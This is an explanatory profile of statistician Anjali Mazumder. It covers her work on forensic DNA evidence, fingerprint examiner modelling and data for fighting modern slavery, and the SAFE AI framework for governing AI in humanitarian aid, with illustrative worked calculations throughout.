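# Anjali Mazumder on AI, justice and human rights

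## 2008 to 2020: statistics for forensic evidence and algorithms in criminal justice

Anjali Mazumder is a statistician at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, where she works on AI and human rights. In her early research, she studied how far a DNA test result should shift a court's view of who left a stain or fathered a child, and which tests are worth doing. She went on to study both the people who judge forensic evidence and the algorithms that police and courts use. Her later work concerns modern slavery and humanitarian aid.

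She has two master's degrees from the University of Toronto, one in measurement and evaluation and one in statistics, and a doctorate in statistics from Oxford (2010). According to the biography published for the 2019 forum of the World Justice Project, a rule-of-law organisation, she has worked for the UK's Medical Research Council, the University of Warwick, Canada's Institute for Work & Health and the Forensic Science Service, a UK forensic laboratory provider that closed in 2012. Also in 2012, she joined the committee that advises Canada's National DNA Databank. When she spoke at a Cambridge workshop in September 2016, the Isaac Newton Institute (2016) listed her under both Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and Warwick. By 2019 she led the Turing's work on AI, justice and human rights and was an assistant research professor at Carnegie Mellon.

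Sources differ on her present title. In the Alan Turing Institute's *EDI strategy report* (2023), on equality, diversity and inclusion, she signed as "AI and Justice and Human Rights Theme Lead". *Dr Anjali Mazumder*, an undated profile from the CDAC Network, a humanitarian alliance, lists her as the Turing's Director of Accountability, Inclusion and Rights, visiting faculty at Cambridge and director of a company called Artworthy Systems. Director is probably the later Turing title, but the profile is partly out of date. It still lists her as a trustee of the Royal Statistical Society, although she left the society's council at the end of 2024, according to its *Introducing our new officers and trustees for 2025*.

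### What a DNA match is worth

Suppose a suspect's DNA profile matches a stain at a crime scene, and one person in a million has that profile. If the suspect left the stain, a match is certain, laboratory mistakes aside. If a random stranger left it, the chance that the suspect would match is one in a million. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which tells a court how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. As Dawid and Mortera, in *Graphical Models for Forensic Analysis*, write it for evidence E and two hypotheses:

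LR = Pr(E | H₁) / Pr(E | H₀)

Here the ratio is one million. Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the odds that held before the test, so the suspect is not necessarily a million times more likely to be guilty than innocent. If 100,001 people, including the suspect, are equally likely to have left the stain, the prior odds are 1 to 100,000. The match raises them to 10 to 1, which makes the probability that the suspect left the stain about 91%. An expert who told the jury that the chance of innocence was one in a million would understate it by a factor of roughly 90,000, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

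The calculation is harder when the defence argues that the DNA came from a relative of the accused. Full brothers inherit the same two copies of a stretch of DNA about a quarter of the time, so a brother is far more likely to match than a stranger. A Bayesian network, which Mazumder's early papers call a probabilistic expert system, represents such dependencies. Each uncertain quantity is a node, with arrows leading to the quantities that depend on it. Each node has a table of probabilities for its states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. In a family, the nodes are the genes each person carries, and the arrows run from parent to child. In a paternity case where the alleged father is dead, an analyst can test his brother or mother and enter the result, and the software then updates the probabilities for him and for the child.

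The same tables can also account for mutation. Under strict rules of inheritance, a single variant that the child could not have received from either the mother or the alleged father reduces the likelihood ratio for paternity to zero. If the tables include a small probability of mutation, the mismatch is still strong evidence against his paternity but does not rule it out by itself.

Dawid and Mortera use an invented robbery to show how different kinds of evidence combine. Intruders cut a hole in a metal grille, and one of them punched a security guard, whose nose bled. The guard counted four men. Police found red fibres on the grille that they could not tell apart from those of the suspect's jumper, and a spray of blood of the guard's type on the jumper. The number of intruders bears on both findings, because with four men present, a guilty suspect might have neither left fibres on the grille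 nor thrown the punch. The diagram shows this, and also shows that, given the number of intruders and whether the suspect was among them, the fibres carry no further information about the blood. If the guard counted correctly, the likelihood ratio for the scientific evidence is then the product of a fibre factor and a blood factor, which the analyst can work out separately.

Networks of this kind work less well when the prosecution and defence accounts contain different events. If the suspect was never in the building, there was no struggle, and a node for "fibres transferred in the struggle" has no sensible state. *Using Chain Event Graphs to Address Asymmetric Evidence in Legal Reasoning*, a talk at the 2016 workshop, addressed this problem. The abstract names James Smith as co-author but doesn't name the speaker, who was almost certainly Mazumder, since she was on the programme and shared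 Smith's affiliation with Warwick. The talk proposed drawing each side's account as a tree of events and building the graph from the trees, so that each branch contains only the questions that arise on it. The case examples concerned how traces transfer and how long they persist. With DNA, that is often the main dispute, because both sides may agree whose DNA it is but disagree about how it got there.

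### Deciding what to test

Mazumder's most distinctive early contribution was about choosing which genetic tests to run, before there are results to interpret. A laboratory can choose among many markers (stretches of DNA that vary from person to person), and often among several relatives to test, and each test costs money. *Informativeness of genetic markers for forensic inference* (Lauritzen and Mazumder, 2008) proposed a score, Iq, for how informative a marker is about a particular forensic question. Steffen Lauritzen, then at Oxford, had helped to build the theory of graphical models that underlies Bayesian networks.

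The older measure of a genetic marker's usefulness in paternity testing is the share of randomly chosen men it would rule out. Lauritzen and Mazumder objected that existing measures ignore complications such as mutation and do not apply directly to complicated identification problems. Their score, Iq, uses probabilities from a Bayesian network, so it can reflect anything the analyst can include in the network.

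Their abstract defines Iq in words, and the paper's keywords include "entropy" and "mutual information". The standard way to turn those ideas into a number is the expected reduction in entropy, which is what the calculation below uses. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H(Q) = −Σ p(q) log₂ p(q)

A yes-or-no question at even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, and a settled question has none. The value of a test X is the uncertainty before it, minus the average uncertainty after it, weighting each possible result by its probability:

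I(Q; X) = H(Q) − Σ p(x) H(Q | X = x)

Suppose a man in a paternity dispute has a 50% chance of being the father, and a marker excludes 80% of non-fathers but never the true father. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.) The test has a 40% chance of excluding him, which would leave no uncertainty. In the other 60% of cases, the probability that he is the father rises to 83%, leaving 0.65 bits of uncertainty. The test therefore reduces the average uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.39, a gain of about 0.61 bits of information. The table shows some variations.

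| Test (illustrative) | Probability of paternity if he is not excluded | Expected reduction in uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One marker, excludes 80% of non-fathers | 83% | 0.61 bits |
| One marker, excludes 50% of non-fathers | 67% | 0.31 bits |
| Two independent markers, each excludes 50% | 80% | 0.55 bits |
| The 80% marker, if 1% of true fathers also appear excluded | 83% | 0.57 bits |

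Two of the weaker markers together provide less than twice the information of one, because some non-fathers would fail both tests. A laboratory therefore cannot simply score markers singly and add up the scores. A marker's value also depends on what is already known. If other evidence had already made the man 90% likely to be the father, the 80% marker would provide only about 0.33 bits.

Lauritzen and Mazumder report that allowing for mutation, and for silent or null alleles (variants that the test fails to show), lowers Iq and can change the order in which markers rank. The last row has a deliberately high error rate to make this visible. Otherwise, their ranking differed only slightly from those of comparable measures. The new score therefore probably changed little for routine paternity cases, and the argument for it depends on the harder ones.

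Those were the subject of Mazumder's 2010 thesis, *Planning in Forensic DNA Identification Using Probabilistic Expert Systems*. In a 2012 conference abstract, *Information-Theoretic Value of Evidence Analysis Using Probabilistic Expert Systems*, Mazumder and Lauritzen explain that the thesis used Iq to plan how many people and markers to test, and which ones. The number of possible plans grows fast. With four available relatives and ten markers, there are 40 possible tests and nearly 848 million ways to pick ten of them. When exact calculation or a full search is infeasible, Mazumder and Lauritzen use Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates the answer from random draws. They also wanted to extend the method to cases with several types of evidence.

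Practitioners had the same planning problem. *Case Assessment and Interpretation of Expert Evidence*, a 2014 guide for judges, lawyers and forensic scientists by Jackson, Aitken and Roberts, includes a long worked example of choosing which techniques to use on a robber's mask. *Choosing supplementary markers in forensic casework* (2014) gives a method for comparing sets of extra markers when the standard set gives an ambiguous result. It is harder to tell whether Iq was used in casework. The University of Copenhagen's record of Lauritzen and Mazumder's paper shows three citations, which suggests that few researchers used the score under that name.

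Entropy also ignores how serious each mistake would be, which matters a great deal to courts. Being 90% sure that a man is the father leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and so does being 90% sure that he is not. In a criminal case, a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal would likewise count the same. A test can also score well without affecting any decision. One that could only move the probability from 50% to either 30% or 70% is worth 0.12 bits, yet it is useless by itself to a court that will act only above 99% or below 1%. Decision theory usually addresses these problems by assigning a loss to each kind of mistake and calculating how much a test reduces the expected loss. Mazumder and Lauritzen do call their framework decision-theoretic, and they point out that information is seldom free, but their stated goal is still to reduce uncertainty.

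### Fingerprint examiners

Any such calculation requires an estimate of how often the test is wrong. Fingerprint comparison depends largely on examiners' judgement, which varies from person to person. Amanda Luby studied those differences in her doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon, which she finished in 2019 under the supervision of Mazumder and the statistician Brian Junker. Luby lists two joint papers with them, a long one in the journal *Behaviormetrika* in 2020 and a shorter one in conference proceedings in 2021. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (Luby, Mazumder and Junker, 2019), the preprint of the longer paper, describes the paper as a survey of recent advances from Luby's thesis, so the modelling should probably be credited to Luby first.

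Examiners in the United States already take proficiency tests, but these are too easy to measure skill well. In a typical test, 300 to 500 participants answer eleven or twelve questions, and the vast majority get everything right. Luby and colleagues instead used the FBI's "Black Box" study, in which 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. The researchers who ran the study knew which pairs matched, and they reported a false positive rate of 0.1% and a false negative rate of 7.5%.

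Taken at face value, those averages mean a declared match is about 925 times more probable when the prints share a source than when they do not (92.5% divided by 0.1%). For an examiner with ten times the average false positive rate, the ratio would drop to about 90. The averages also exclude "inconclusive" answers, which made up 4,907 of the 17,121 responses (29%), so an examiner can avoid recorded errors by declining to decide.

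Luby and colleagues borrowed their tools from educational testing, treating examiners as pupils and pairs of prints as exam questions. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, each examiner i has a proficiency θᵢ, each pair j has a difficulty bⱼ, and the probability of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

When proficiency equals difficulty, the chance is 50%, and when it is two units higher, 88%. Because the model estimates both quantities together, examiners who saw different prints can be compared. Even among examiners who scored between 94% and 96%, estimated proficiency varied substantially, as did the share of pairs on which they reached a conclusion.

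An examiner who had made a false positive error still received a relatively high proficiency estimate because of a low false negative rate, a result that should concern courts. The Rasch score weighs the two errors equally, a flaw it shares with the entropy measure. This version of the model also treats inconclusive answers as if they were missing purely by chance. The paper adopts this assumption for illustration, but it is hard to believe because examiners can choose which pairs to leave undecided.

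A second model keeps the inconclusive answers and breaks each response into a tree of yes-or-no steps: whether the crime-scene print has any value, whether the pair contains enough information to go on, whether it looks more like a match or a non-match, and whether the examiner is willing to commit to that leaning. Each step has its own examiner tendency and its own effect of the prints. Examiners differed most in their tendency to call prints worthless and their willingness to commit. Most gave 20 to 40 inconclusive answers, but some gave as few as 5 and others as many as 60, and the variation remained after the model allowed for which prints each person had seen. Differences between prints still mattered more than differences between examiners, with estimated effects that were generally more extreme.

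Luby and colleagues also used the tree model to estimate how a typical examiner would respond to a given pair. Examiner 55 called pair 556 inconclusive, with features close to a match. The prints came from different sources, and the model put the probability of an exclusion at 78%, against 20% for the answer the examiner gave. A trainer might flag that response as indecision. Applying the model to all 744 pairs produces an answer key that covers "no value" and "inconclusive", which no official key does. A key based on the most common response works less well. On pair 665, nine examiners said "no value", four were undecided and eight correctly excluded a match, so that key would mark the eight as wrong. The tree model's key gives exclusion as the expected answer for that pair. The model also fitted the data better than three alternatives, with an in-sample prediction error of 12% against 14%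 to 19%.

Examiners do not always agree with themselves, which limits how finely anyone can model these judgements. In an FBI follow-up, 72 examiners looked again at 25 pairs. They repeated 89% of their identifications and 90% of their exclusions, but only 68% of their inconclusive answers. When the stated reason had been "insufficient" information, they gave it again 21% of the time.

The practical recommendation is that examiners get feedback on mistaken "no value" and "inconclusive" calls as well as on false matches. This is modest and seems right, since dropping a usable print can let a guilty person go free and using a worthless one can produce a false identification. The data cannot explain why examiners differ. For privacy reasons, the FBI could not release the prints or details of the examiners' training and years of service. Luby and colleagues also leave open how well examiners'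 behaviour in a study predicts their behaviour in real investigations.

### Algorithms in justice

Mazumder's work on algorithms that police and courts use is much harder to trace. Her 2019 World Justice Project biography lists bias measures and fairness methods for algorithms in justice among her Turing projects, along with ways to quantify bias in the databases behind predictions and decisions. It also lists her in a session at that year's World Justice Forum in The Hague, "Algorithms in Justice and Justice in Algorithms: Fairness to Whom?" A hypothetical risk score shows why that question is hard to answer. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group go on to reoffend and 20 of 100 in another, and that in both groups the score flags 60% of reoffenders and is right about 60% of the people it flags. A flag is then equally reliable in both groups. Yet the score wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people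 in the first group who would not reoffend, or 40%, and only 8 of 80 in the second, or 10%. If the reoffending figures also partly reflect where police patrol, the database is biased before anyone builds a score on it. There is no record of how Mazumder would resolve such a conflict. She appears to have published no paper and given no talk or parliamentary evidence on predictive policing or risk scores, and the Turing's research on policing by Marion Oswald and other colleagues is separate from hers.

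## 2019 to 2024: the Turing's human rights theme and data against modern slavery

Mazumder's work on modern slavery is much better documented than her work on policing algorithms. Modern slavery covers exploitation that a person cannot refuse or leave, including forced labour and human trafficking. Both subjects were part of the Turing's theme on AI and human rights, which CDAC Network says she established. Her World Justice Project biography lists a third strand, statistics and the law. She told DataIQ, a publication for data professionals, that she worked across the institute's programmes on AI (chiefly safe and ethical AI), defence and security, and public policy.

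A later Alan Turing Institute job notice, *Research Assistant, Data Sharing for Human Rights Applications*, calls the area "AI for Human Rights, Equality and Inclusion". By then the area put more weight on involving affected people and on accountability for algorithms, and the slavery research had extended to migration, conflict, refugees and gender-based violence. The defence and security programme still provided part of the money, which is slightly awkward because many of the people the work aims to protect have reason to fear police and border officials.

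The notice also lists the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, as a collaborator, but does not mention Mazumder having a role in it. David Leslie led the data justice project that the partnership helped fund, according to BMJ's *David Leslie*.

### Counting hidden people

In the DataIQ interview, Mazumder used the estimate current in 2019, that about 40 million people worldwide were in modern slavery. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a United Nations University policy brief, Khan (2023) reports the 2022 estimate of 50 million. Both figures are estimates because exploiters hide what they do. Mazumder gave forced labour at sea and domestic servitude as cases where victims are especially hard to find.

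Statisticians can estimate the number of unrecorded victims by comparing lists. Suppose the police in a city know of 200 victims, charities know of 150, and 30 people are on both lists. (These figures are invented.) The police know 30 of the charities' 150 clients, or 20%. If they also know 20% of all victims, the total is 200 divided by 0.2:

N ≈ (200 × 150) / 30 = 1,000

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap between the lists. If the police refer people to the charities, so that 60 are on both lists, the same calculation gives 500. If misspelt names hide half of the 30 true matches, it gives 2,000.

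Silverman, in *What is Modern Slavery?*, describes using multiple systems estimation, a more elaborate version of this method, to estimate 10,000 to 13,000 victims in the UK. The *Modern Slavery Prevalence Methods Scoping Review* from Rights Lab, a research centre at the University of Nottingham, reports that other methods and data have produced figures as high as 136,000.

The records behind such estimates also reflect where officials have looked. One participant in a study that Mazumder co-wrote suspected that UK data over-represented Romanian victims because agencies had put extra money and expertise into Romanian cases. No single body holds all the records. A victim may have dealt with a hospital, a helpline, a bank and the police, each with its own definitions and its own legal concerns about sharing data. In a 2020 interview for *The Modern Slavery Act*, a feature by the law firm Bates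 Wells, Mazumder said that data sat in silos and that nobody knew who had which pieces. She called sharing across sectors "a priority and a real challenge".

These gaps make it hard to judge progress on Target 8.7, the UN Sustainable Development Goals target on ending forced labour, modern slavery, trafficking and child labour. The target's 2025 deadline applied to child labour, and governments missed it. The International Labour Organization and UNICEF estimated that about 138 million children were in child labour in 2024. The deadline for the other aims is 2030. DataIQ gives 2025 as the date for the whole target, but also reports Mazumder saying that 9,000 people a day would have to leave slavery to meet it. Freeing 40 million people at that rate would take about 12 years, so she was probably working from 2030. She was right to doubt that pace. Freeing 50 million people by the end of 2030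 would now take more than 30,000 a day, even if nobody new were exploited.

### Code 8.7

Code 8.7, named after the target, began as a conference at the UN in New York on 19 and 20 February 2019. It brought AI researchers together with anti-slavery groups, with over 30 speakers and 120 participants. Mazumder represented the Turing on the organising committee. Landman, Trodd and colleagues (2019), in *Code 8.7*, the conference report, include a summary of her talk by Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University. Mazumder said that AI was no silver bullet but could help to:

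- estimate how common slavery is and map who is vulnerable;
- understand how people come to be exploited, and so prevent it;
- find perpetrators and victims;
- build tools reliable enough for evidence in court;
- direct support to where it is most useful.

Sharlena Powell, one of four survivors who attended on scholarships, found the event inclusive but objected to a speaker's remark that survivors rarely talk about the future. She called such comments disempowering.

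Two months later, the nine organisers, including Mazumder, published *Code 8.7* (Cockayne, Bliss and colleagues, 2019), an account of what was missing. They reported plenty of basic research and small experiments but few tools working at scale. Researchers had no standard way to record forced labour or trafficking. Survivors and front-line groups did not trust others to keep their data safe and not sell it. Nobody knew how much money funders were spending. The organisers suggested a "Global Slavery Observatory" with near-real-time maps, software for managing victims' cases, risk models, and analysis of financial data.

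The committee met at the Turing in June 2019 to plan the next steps, according to United Nations University's *History of Code 8.7*. In March 2020 it held a workshop with the Computing Community Consortium, a US body that helps computer scientists set research agendas. More than fifty researchers, practitioners and survivors took part. The workshop's report came out in June 2021, with Mazumder as one of seven steering committee members. The Global Observatory appears in the report only as part of an imagined future, so it had probably made little progress.

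### Finding where to intervene

Mazumder told DataIQ that her own approach was "modelling pathways of exploitation" to find points where someone could prevent harm. She asked a similar question in her forensic thesis, about which tests are worth doing, but here she aims to change what happens as well as learn about it.

An invented example shows why the point of intervention matters. Suppose 10,000 people see a fake job advertisement, 500 reply, 100 travel and 60 end up in forced labour. A warning that stops half of the replies would prevent about 30 cases, as would checks that stop half of the travellers. The warning has to reach 10,000 people, but it does little harm to those who didn't need it. The checks require officials to pick out 100 people from everyone making the same journey, and a mistake could make an ordinary migrant lose a real job.

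The interview contains no worked model or results, but Mazumder was more specific at a February 2021 webinar. *How AI is helping uncover modern slavery*, an article from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, summarises what she said. Her team was looking for traffickers' money by mapping who pays whom and flagging unusual patterns. Because banks and police cannot simply pool their records, she proposed combining AI with techniques such as multi-party computation.

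In a simple version, three banks want to know the total amount of money that went to one suspect account. Each bank splits its own figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the result. The announced results add up to the total, and no bank has seen another's figure.

### The 2021 research agenda

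*CCC / Code 8.7 Applying AI in the Fight Against Modern Slavery* (Bliss, Briers and colleagues, 2021) matches the needs of anti-slavery groups to a 20-year plan for US AI research. Its goals were expected to take years or decades, and five fictional scenarios illustrate them. Because the data are poor, the paper proposes systems that record where each piece of information came from, give less weight to unreliable sources and state how uncertain they are. These systems should also detect when their training data have gone out of date, because traffickers change their methods. The paper also proposes shared repositories of data prepared for AI, including maps of the links between people, places and events.

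The most ambitious proposal is a personal assistant for survivors. In the scenario, Susan, a trafficking survivor, gets an eviction notice, and the assistant explains her rights, finds legal aid and steers her away from unsafe contacts. In 2021 Bliss and colleagues noted that language systems struggled even with sarcasm. Today's chatbots can do much of the explaining, but identifying a dangerous landlord or helper is harder because it takes knowledge that better language skills do not provide.

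Another scenario runs all the way from data to intervention:

1. Alex, a researcher at an NGO, obtains data on weather, migration, credit and conflict, and builds relationships with shelters and support groups.
2. Survivors describe the "tipping points" at which they became easy to exploit, and the system learns from their accounts.
3. The system picks out a very poor farming community where drought and then floods have ruined crops and killed livestock. People there cannot borrow cheaply, so many are likely to take risky jobs in the city.
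4. It alerts the authorities before people leave, and gives its reasons and its doubts.
5. Officials offer loans, safer jobs or schooling. The system records what worked and what failed.

The closest real example from Code 8.7 is a project in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, by James Goulding's team at Nottingham. The team ran a field survey with the World Bank to estimate the risk of slavery, then looked for patterns in phone and mobile-money data that matched the results. Areas that used more mobile money were less vulnerable to domestic slavery and forced labour. But the model also flagged slums near an industrial area with relatively good pay, where Goulding thought the promise of work might be drawing people into a trap. He said resources should go there. ITU's account stops at roughly the fourth of Alex's five steps and does not report whether anyone acted on the map.

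### Has any tool reduced exploitation?

None of the Code 8.7 reports records a measured fall in exploitation. The closest is an IBM speaker's statement at the 2019 conference that people had used the company's reporting app to disrupt trafficking businesses, but the conference report gives no figures. Bliss and colleagues explain that good evidence is scarce because researchers often lack a baseline, struggle to set up control groups and cannot tell whether an intervention ended the exploitation or moved it elsewhere.

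Despite these difficulties, Alex's scenario could be tested. If there were only enough money for loans in half of the communities the system flagged, officials could choose that half at random and survey all the flagged communities a year later, along with neighbouring areas in case recruiters had moved there. This would test the loans, but to test the system, researchers would also need to compare its choices with those of local staff who know the area.

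The lack of ground truth (confirmed cases against which to check a prediction) also makes every alert harder to interpret. Satellite researchers can count brick kilns in South Asia, where bonded labour is common, but Landman and colleagues say this finds sites with a high probability of slavery and does not measure slavery itself. Alerts about individual people are riskier. Suppose a system flags 90% of victims and 5% of everyone else. A flag then multiplies the odds that someone is a victim by 18 (the likelihood ratio), but those odds start low because victims are rare. The table applies these rates to a UK population of 68 million and to two smaller groups.

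| Group screened (illustrative system) | Share who are victims | Chance that a flagged person is a victim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone in the UK, lowest estimate (10,000 victims) | 0.015% | 0.3% |
| Everyone in the UK, highest estimate (136,000 victims) | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| A group in which 1 in 100 is a victim | 1% | 15% |
| A group in which 1 in 10 is a victim | 10% | 67% |

Screening therefore makes sense only in groups where exploitation is already common. These tend to be migrants and poorly paid workers, who would bear most of the false alarms. Bliss and colleagues even suggest it would be useful to capture text messages with prospective employers as a sign that a community is about to take risky work, which in practice would mean someone reading the private messages of poor people looking for a job.

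### Safeguards

Bliss and colleagues recognised the danger and built safeguards into their scenarios. People would be able to withdraw their data, and the system would ask them each year whether they still agreed to its use. It would also log who had opened or changed a record and check new data for bias. They wanted real projects to hire survivors as paid developers. These rules are sensible for data that a survivor knowingly hands over, but they fit badly with the Global Observatory in the same report, which also monitors social media photos and video from public places as needed. Someone who walks past a camera has no practical way to give or renew consent.

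Khan raises similar worries in a 2023 brief based on a roundtable of 48 investors, companies, researchers and others. The groups most likely to suffer modern slavery are also those AI is most likely to discriminate against. Survivors had criticised some technology companies for failing to protect their privacy. Employers or others could use monitoring technology against workers, so Khan calls for built-in safeguards and government regulation.

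The brief also covers a less intrusive use of AI, reading the statements that large companies must publish under the UK's Modern Slavery Act. Companies produce an estimated 12,000 to 17,000 a year, and a volunteer needs about an hour to assess one. A misreading harms the company first, although workers can also suffer if investors respond by withdrawing their money. The bigger problem is that the statements contain little useful detail. Mazumder made a similar point in 2020, saying that their quality and effectiveness were unclear. Her colleagues wrote the Turing's main report on data for investors, *Data for investor action on modern slavery* (Ostmann, Harris et al., 2021), and she was not an author.

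### Sharing data for human rights

Mazumder led her next project with Mark Briers, also of the Turing, and the partners included Oxford's Bonavero Institute and the Open Data Institute. The overall goal was to enable data sharing, according to *Enabling trust, security and privacy in addressing modern slavery*, a page from Modern Slavery PEC, the UK research centre that funded the project. The project was to concentrate on domestic servitude, about which least was known, and online sexual exploitation, which was overwhelming policymakers.

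The paper that followed, *The tensions of data sharing for human rights* (Hancock, Mahesh and colleagues, 2024), is much more cautious. Mazumder was listed last of five authors. The team interviewed 37 people in 2021 and 2022, including eleven from non-profits and ten from police forces or other law enforcement agencies. The rest came from government, business and research. Many saw sharing data as a moral duty. A civil servant described a "goldmine" of unused data, and a consultant hoped that sharing would spare victims from telling their story repeatedly. Interviewees often blamed the law for blocking sharing, but Hancock and colleagues concluded that many of the obstacles came from misunderstanding data protection law, which allows fair and proportionate sharing.

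The more serious problem was what happened to data afterwards. Interviewees described sensitive case records kept in improvised spreadsheets, and agencies that took in data like a "black hole" and gave nothing back. One interviewee pointed out that someone with local knowledge could identify a person by combining several anonymous datasets.

In 2018 two NGOs complained that police were passing victims' details to the Home Office for immigration enforcement. The police inspectorate found evidence that this could help abusers, who use the threat of police involvement to control their victims. It called for a firewall between the police and the Home Office, but the Home Office declined.

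This undermines much of the technical case for sharing. Multi-party computation can stop one bank from seeing another's records, but it would not have helped here, because the police passed the details on deliberately and legally. Greater accuracy would not have helped either, since correctly identifying a victim can still lead to that person's deportation. Until there is a firewall, the benefit of finding more victims in the UK depends on who else learns their names, and Hancock and colleagues are right to treat the sharing itself as a human rights risk.

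They did not interview victims, and say that further research should. They expect the same problems in humanitarian work. As an example, they cite a 2021 Human Rights Watch report that the UN refugee agency had shared data on Rohingya refugees with the government of Bangladesh. Bangladesh passed the data to Myanmar, the country the refugees had fled.

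## 2025 and 2026: assessing the impact of AI in humanitarian aid

Aid agencies hold detailed data on people who depend on them for food, shelter and cash, and some now use AI to help decide who gets aid first. Mazumder's main published work on this is SAFE AI, the Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical AI in humanitarian action. She wrote it with Helen McElhinney, who runs CDAC Network, Michael Tjalve of Humanitarian AI Advisory, Suzy Madigan and Sarah Spencer. The UK Foreign Office funded the project and hosted its soft launch on 17 March 2025, with over 40 people attending in person and another 50 online, according to ReliefWeb's *FCDO SAFE AI Roundtable*.

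The main text is *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). Its five authors do not say who wrote which part. Mazumder may have written the material on testing, which is closest to her training as a statistician, but this is only a guess. The team used AI tools to synthesise research and help with drafting. One of the five, Spencer, now works for the funder, the Foreign Office.

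Version 1.1 came out in May 2026, and version 1.2 replaced it in August. According to the summary on CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* page, the new version has the same four stages, three risk tiers and central record. The more detailed rules below come from version 1.1, and some may have changed since.

### Human rights impact assessments

In a human rights impact assessment, an organisation works out how a system could affect people's rights so that it can prevent or remedy harm. Assessors describe the system and everyone it affects, including people who will never use it. They then identify the rights at stake, which for a model that selects families for aid include privacy, equal treatment, an adequate standard of living and a remedy when something goes wrong. For each right, they judge how serious the harm could be, how many people it could reach, how likely it is and whether it is reversible.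 They consult the people affected, change or drop the design, and keep checking after launch. Unlike in a simple cost-benefit analysis, gains for most people do not cancel out a serious violation for a few, so a model that gets cash to 95% of families faster still fails if it excludes the rest because of their ethnicity.

The Turing's best-known method of this kind is HUDERIA, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. David Leslie's team, not Mazumder, developed it, and the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted it in November 2024. It has four parts: an analysis of the context, engagement with the people affected, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them.

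The companion volume, *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), includes an impact assessment based on the four humanitarian principles of humanity, impartiality, neutrality and independence. It treats a full human rights impact assessment as an optional extra for higher-risk uses. SAFE AI's own assessment covers much of the same ground, including discrimination, privacy and redress. It also raises questions that a list of rights might miss, such as whether an agency's choice of supplier makes it look aligned with one side in a war. The drawback is that humanitarian principles often lack the legal duties that usually come with rights.

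### The governance gap

In a March 2026 briefing, *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*, McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve make the case for a shared framework. They argue that AI already determines who receives aid and who is excluded, while the sector has no common system for governing those decisions. Use has outpaced policy. LSE (2026), in a consultancy paper for the asylum research organisation ACCORD, cites 2025 figures showing that about 70% of humanitarian workers used AI at least weekly, while under a quarter of organisations had a formal policy. Those figures cover all uses, though, and most are probably closer to drafting reports than to choosing who gets aid.

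Even an excellent AI policy at one agency can leave most of the problem unsolved. McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues point out in *SAFE AI Framework* that a refugee's data may pass through several agencies, and that every system that processes it can affect her even if she never sees one. If each agency sets its own standard, she cannot tell whether they all treat her with the same care, and no agency can independently verify its own work. Local organisations often hold the most detailed data and have the least capacity to protect it, yet the pooled funds closest to affected communities carry no conditions on AI.

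This is a good argument for common standards and outside checks. But each agency is still responsible for its own model, because it can tell people about the model, test it on different groups and offer an appeal without waiting for the rest of the sector.

### Tiers, gates and red lines

SAFE AI sorts uses of AI into tiers by risk, regardless of the size of the organisation. An organisation that is unsure which tier applies should choose the higher one.

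| Tier | Kind of use | Main requirements | Typical time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: baseline | Internal advice that staff can easily reverse | First impact assessment, short Transparency Card | 1 to 2 days |
| 2: enhanced | AI shapes priorities or targeting, but people oversee it | Both impact assessments, full Card, technical assurance, some co-design with communities | 1 to 2 weeks |
| 3: high risk | AI directly affects access to aid, protection or information, or runs automatically at scale | Everything in tier 2, full co-design, ongoing monitoring, probably independent specialists | Varies |

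A project has four stages, each with a decision gate: defining the problem, design, development, and deployment with monitoring. The organisation carries out the impact assessment at the first gate to decide whether AI is the right tool, and at the second to check the design. It tests the finished system at the third. The fourth gate applies for as long as the system runs, and after each review the organisation must decide whether to continue, adjust the system, raise the problem with the supplier, pause the system or shut it down.

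Four red lines apply from the start. A project should not go ahead if the organisation cannot prevent the system from:

- creating or materially increasing protection or safeguarding risks;
- spreading dangerous misinformation at scale;
- excluding particular groups in ways that nobody can detect and correct;
- making the organisation so reliant on suppliers that it loses its independence or gets drawn into a conflict.

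Further grounds for refusing to use AI include having no way for people to challenge a decision, having no named person who is accountable, and wanting it mainly because of urgency, cost pressure or a donor's expectations.

The Transparency Card is the project's running record of what the system does, where its data comes from, what could go wrong, who is responsible and how to complain. The organisation must publish it before launch and tell affected people about the system through channels they already use. McElhinney and colleagues suggest testing whether a front-line worker could share the Card with someone during a routine interaction. Staff update the Card after every incident. If the Card for a complex tier 2 or 3 system never records a problem, reviewers should treat that as a warning.

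An agency loses most of its leverage once it has signed a contract, so it should first secure a right to audit. This lets the agency or a qualified outsider inspect the system's documentation, logs, performance records and the origins of its training data. The right should outlast the contract. A short clause is enough for tier 1, while tiers 2 and 3 need terms on outside access, how often audits happen and who may see the findings. If the supplier refuses to grant the right, the agency should not sign. Agencies will find it hard to impose these terms on the largest AI companies, which have little reason to open their training data to one charity. McElhinney and colleagues suggest that agencies join together to press such suppliers.

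### A model that ranks families for cash

Suppose 10,000 displaced families need cash and an agency can afford to help 3,000. The agency buys a model that ranks the families by predicted need, using registration records and mobile phone data. If staff review the ranking and choose the families themselves, the model is in tier 2. If the agency starts paying the top 3,000 automatically, the model moves to tier 3, because the ranking alone determines who gets cash.

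In practice the distinction is unclear. A caseworker with two minutes per family will probably accept almost every ranking. Reviewers are supposed to check how often staff override the system, but there is no minimum rate for human oversight to count. McElhinney and colleagues also call for full co-design whenever a system directly affects people through eligibility or targeting, which seems to cover this model even while staff decide. Given the rule about uncertainty, the agency would be wise to treat the model as tier 3 from the start.

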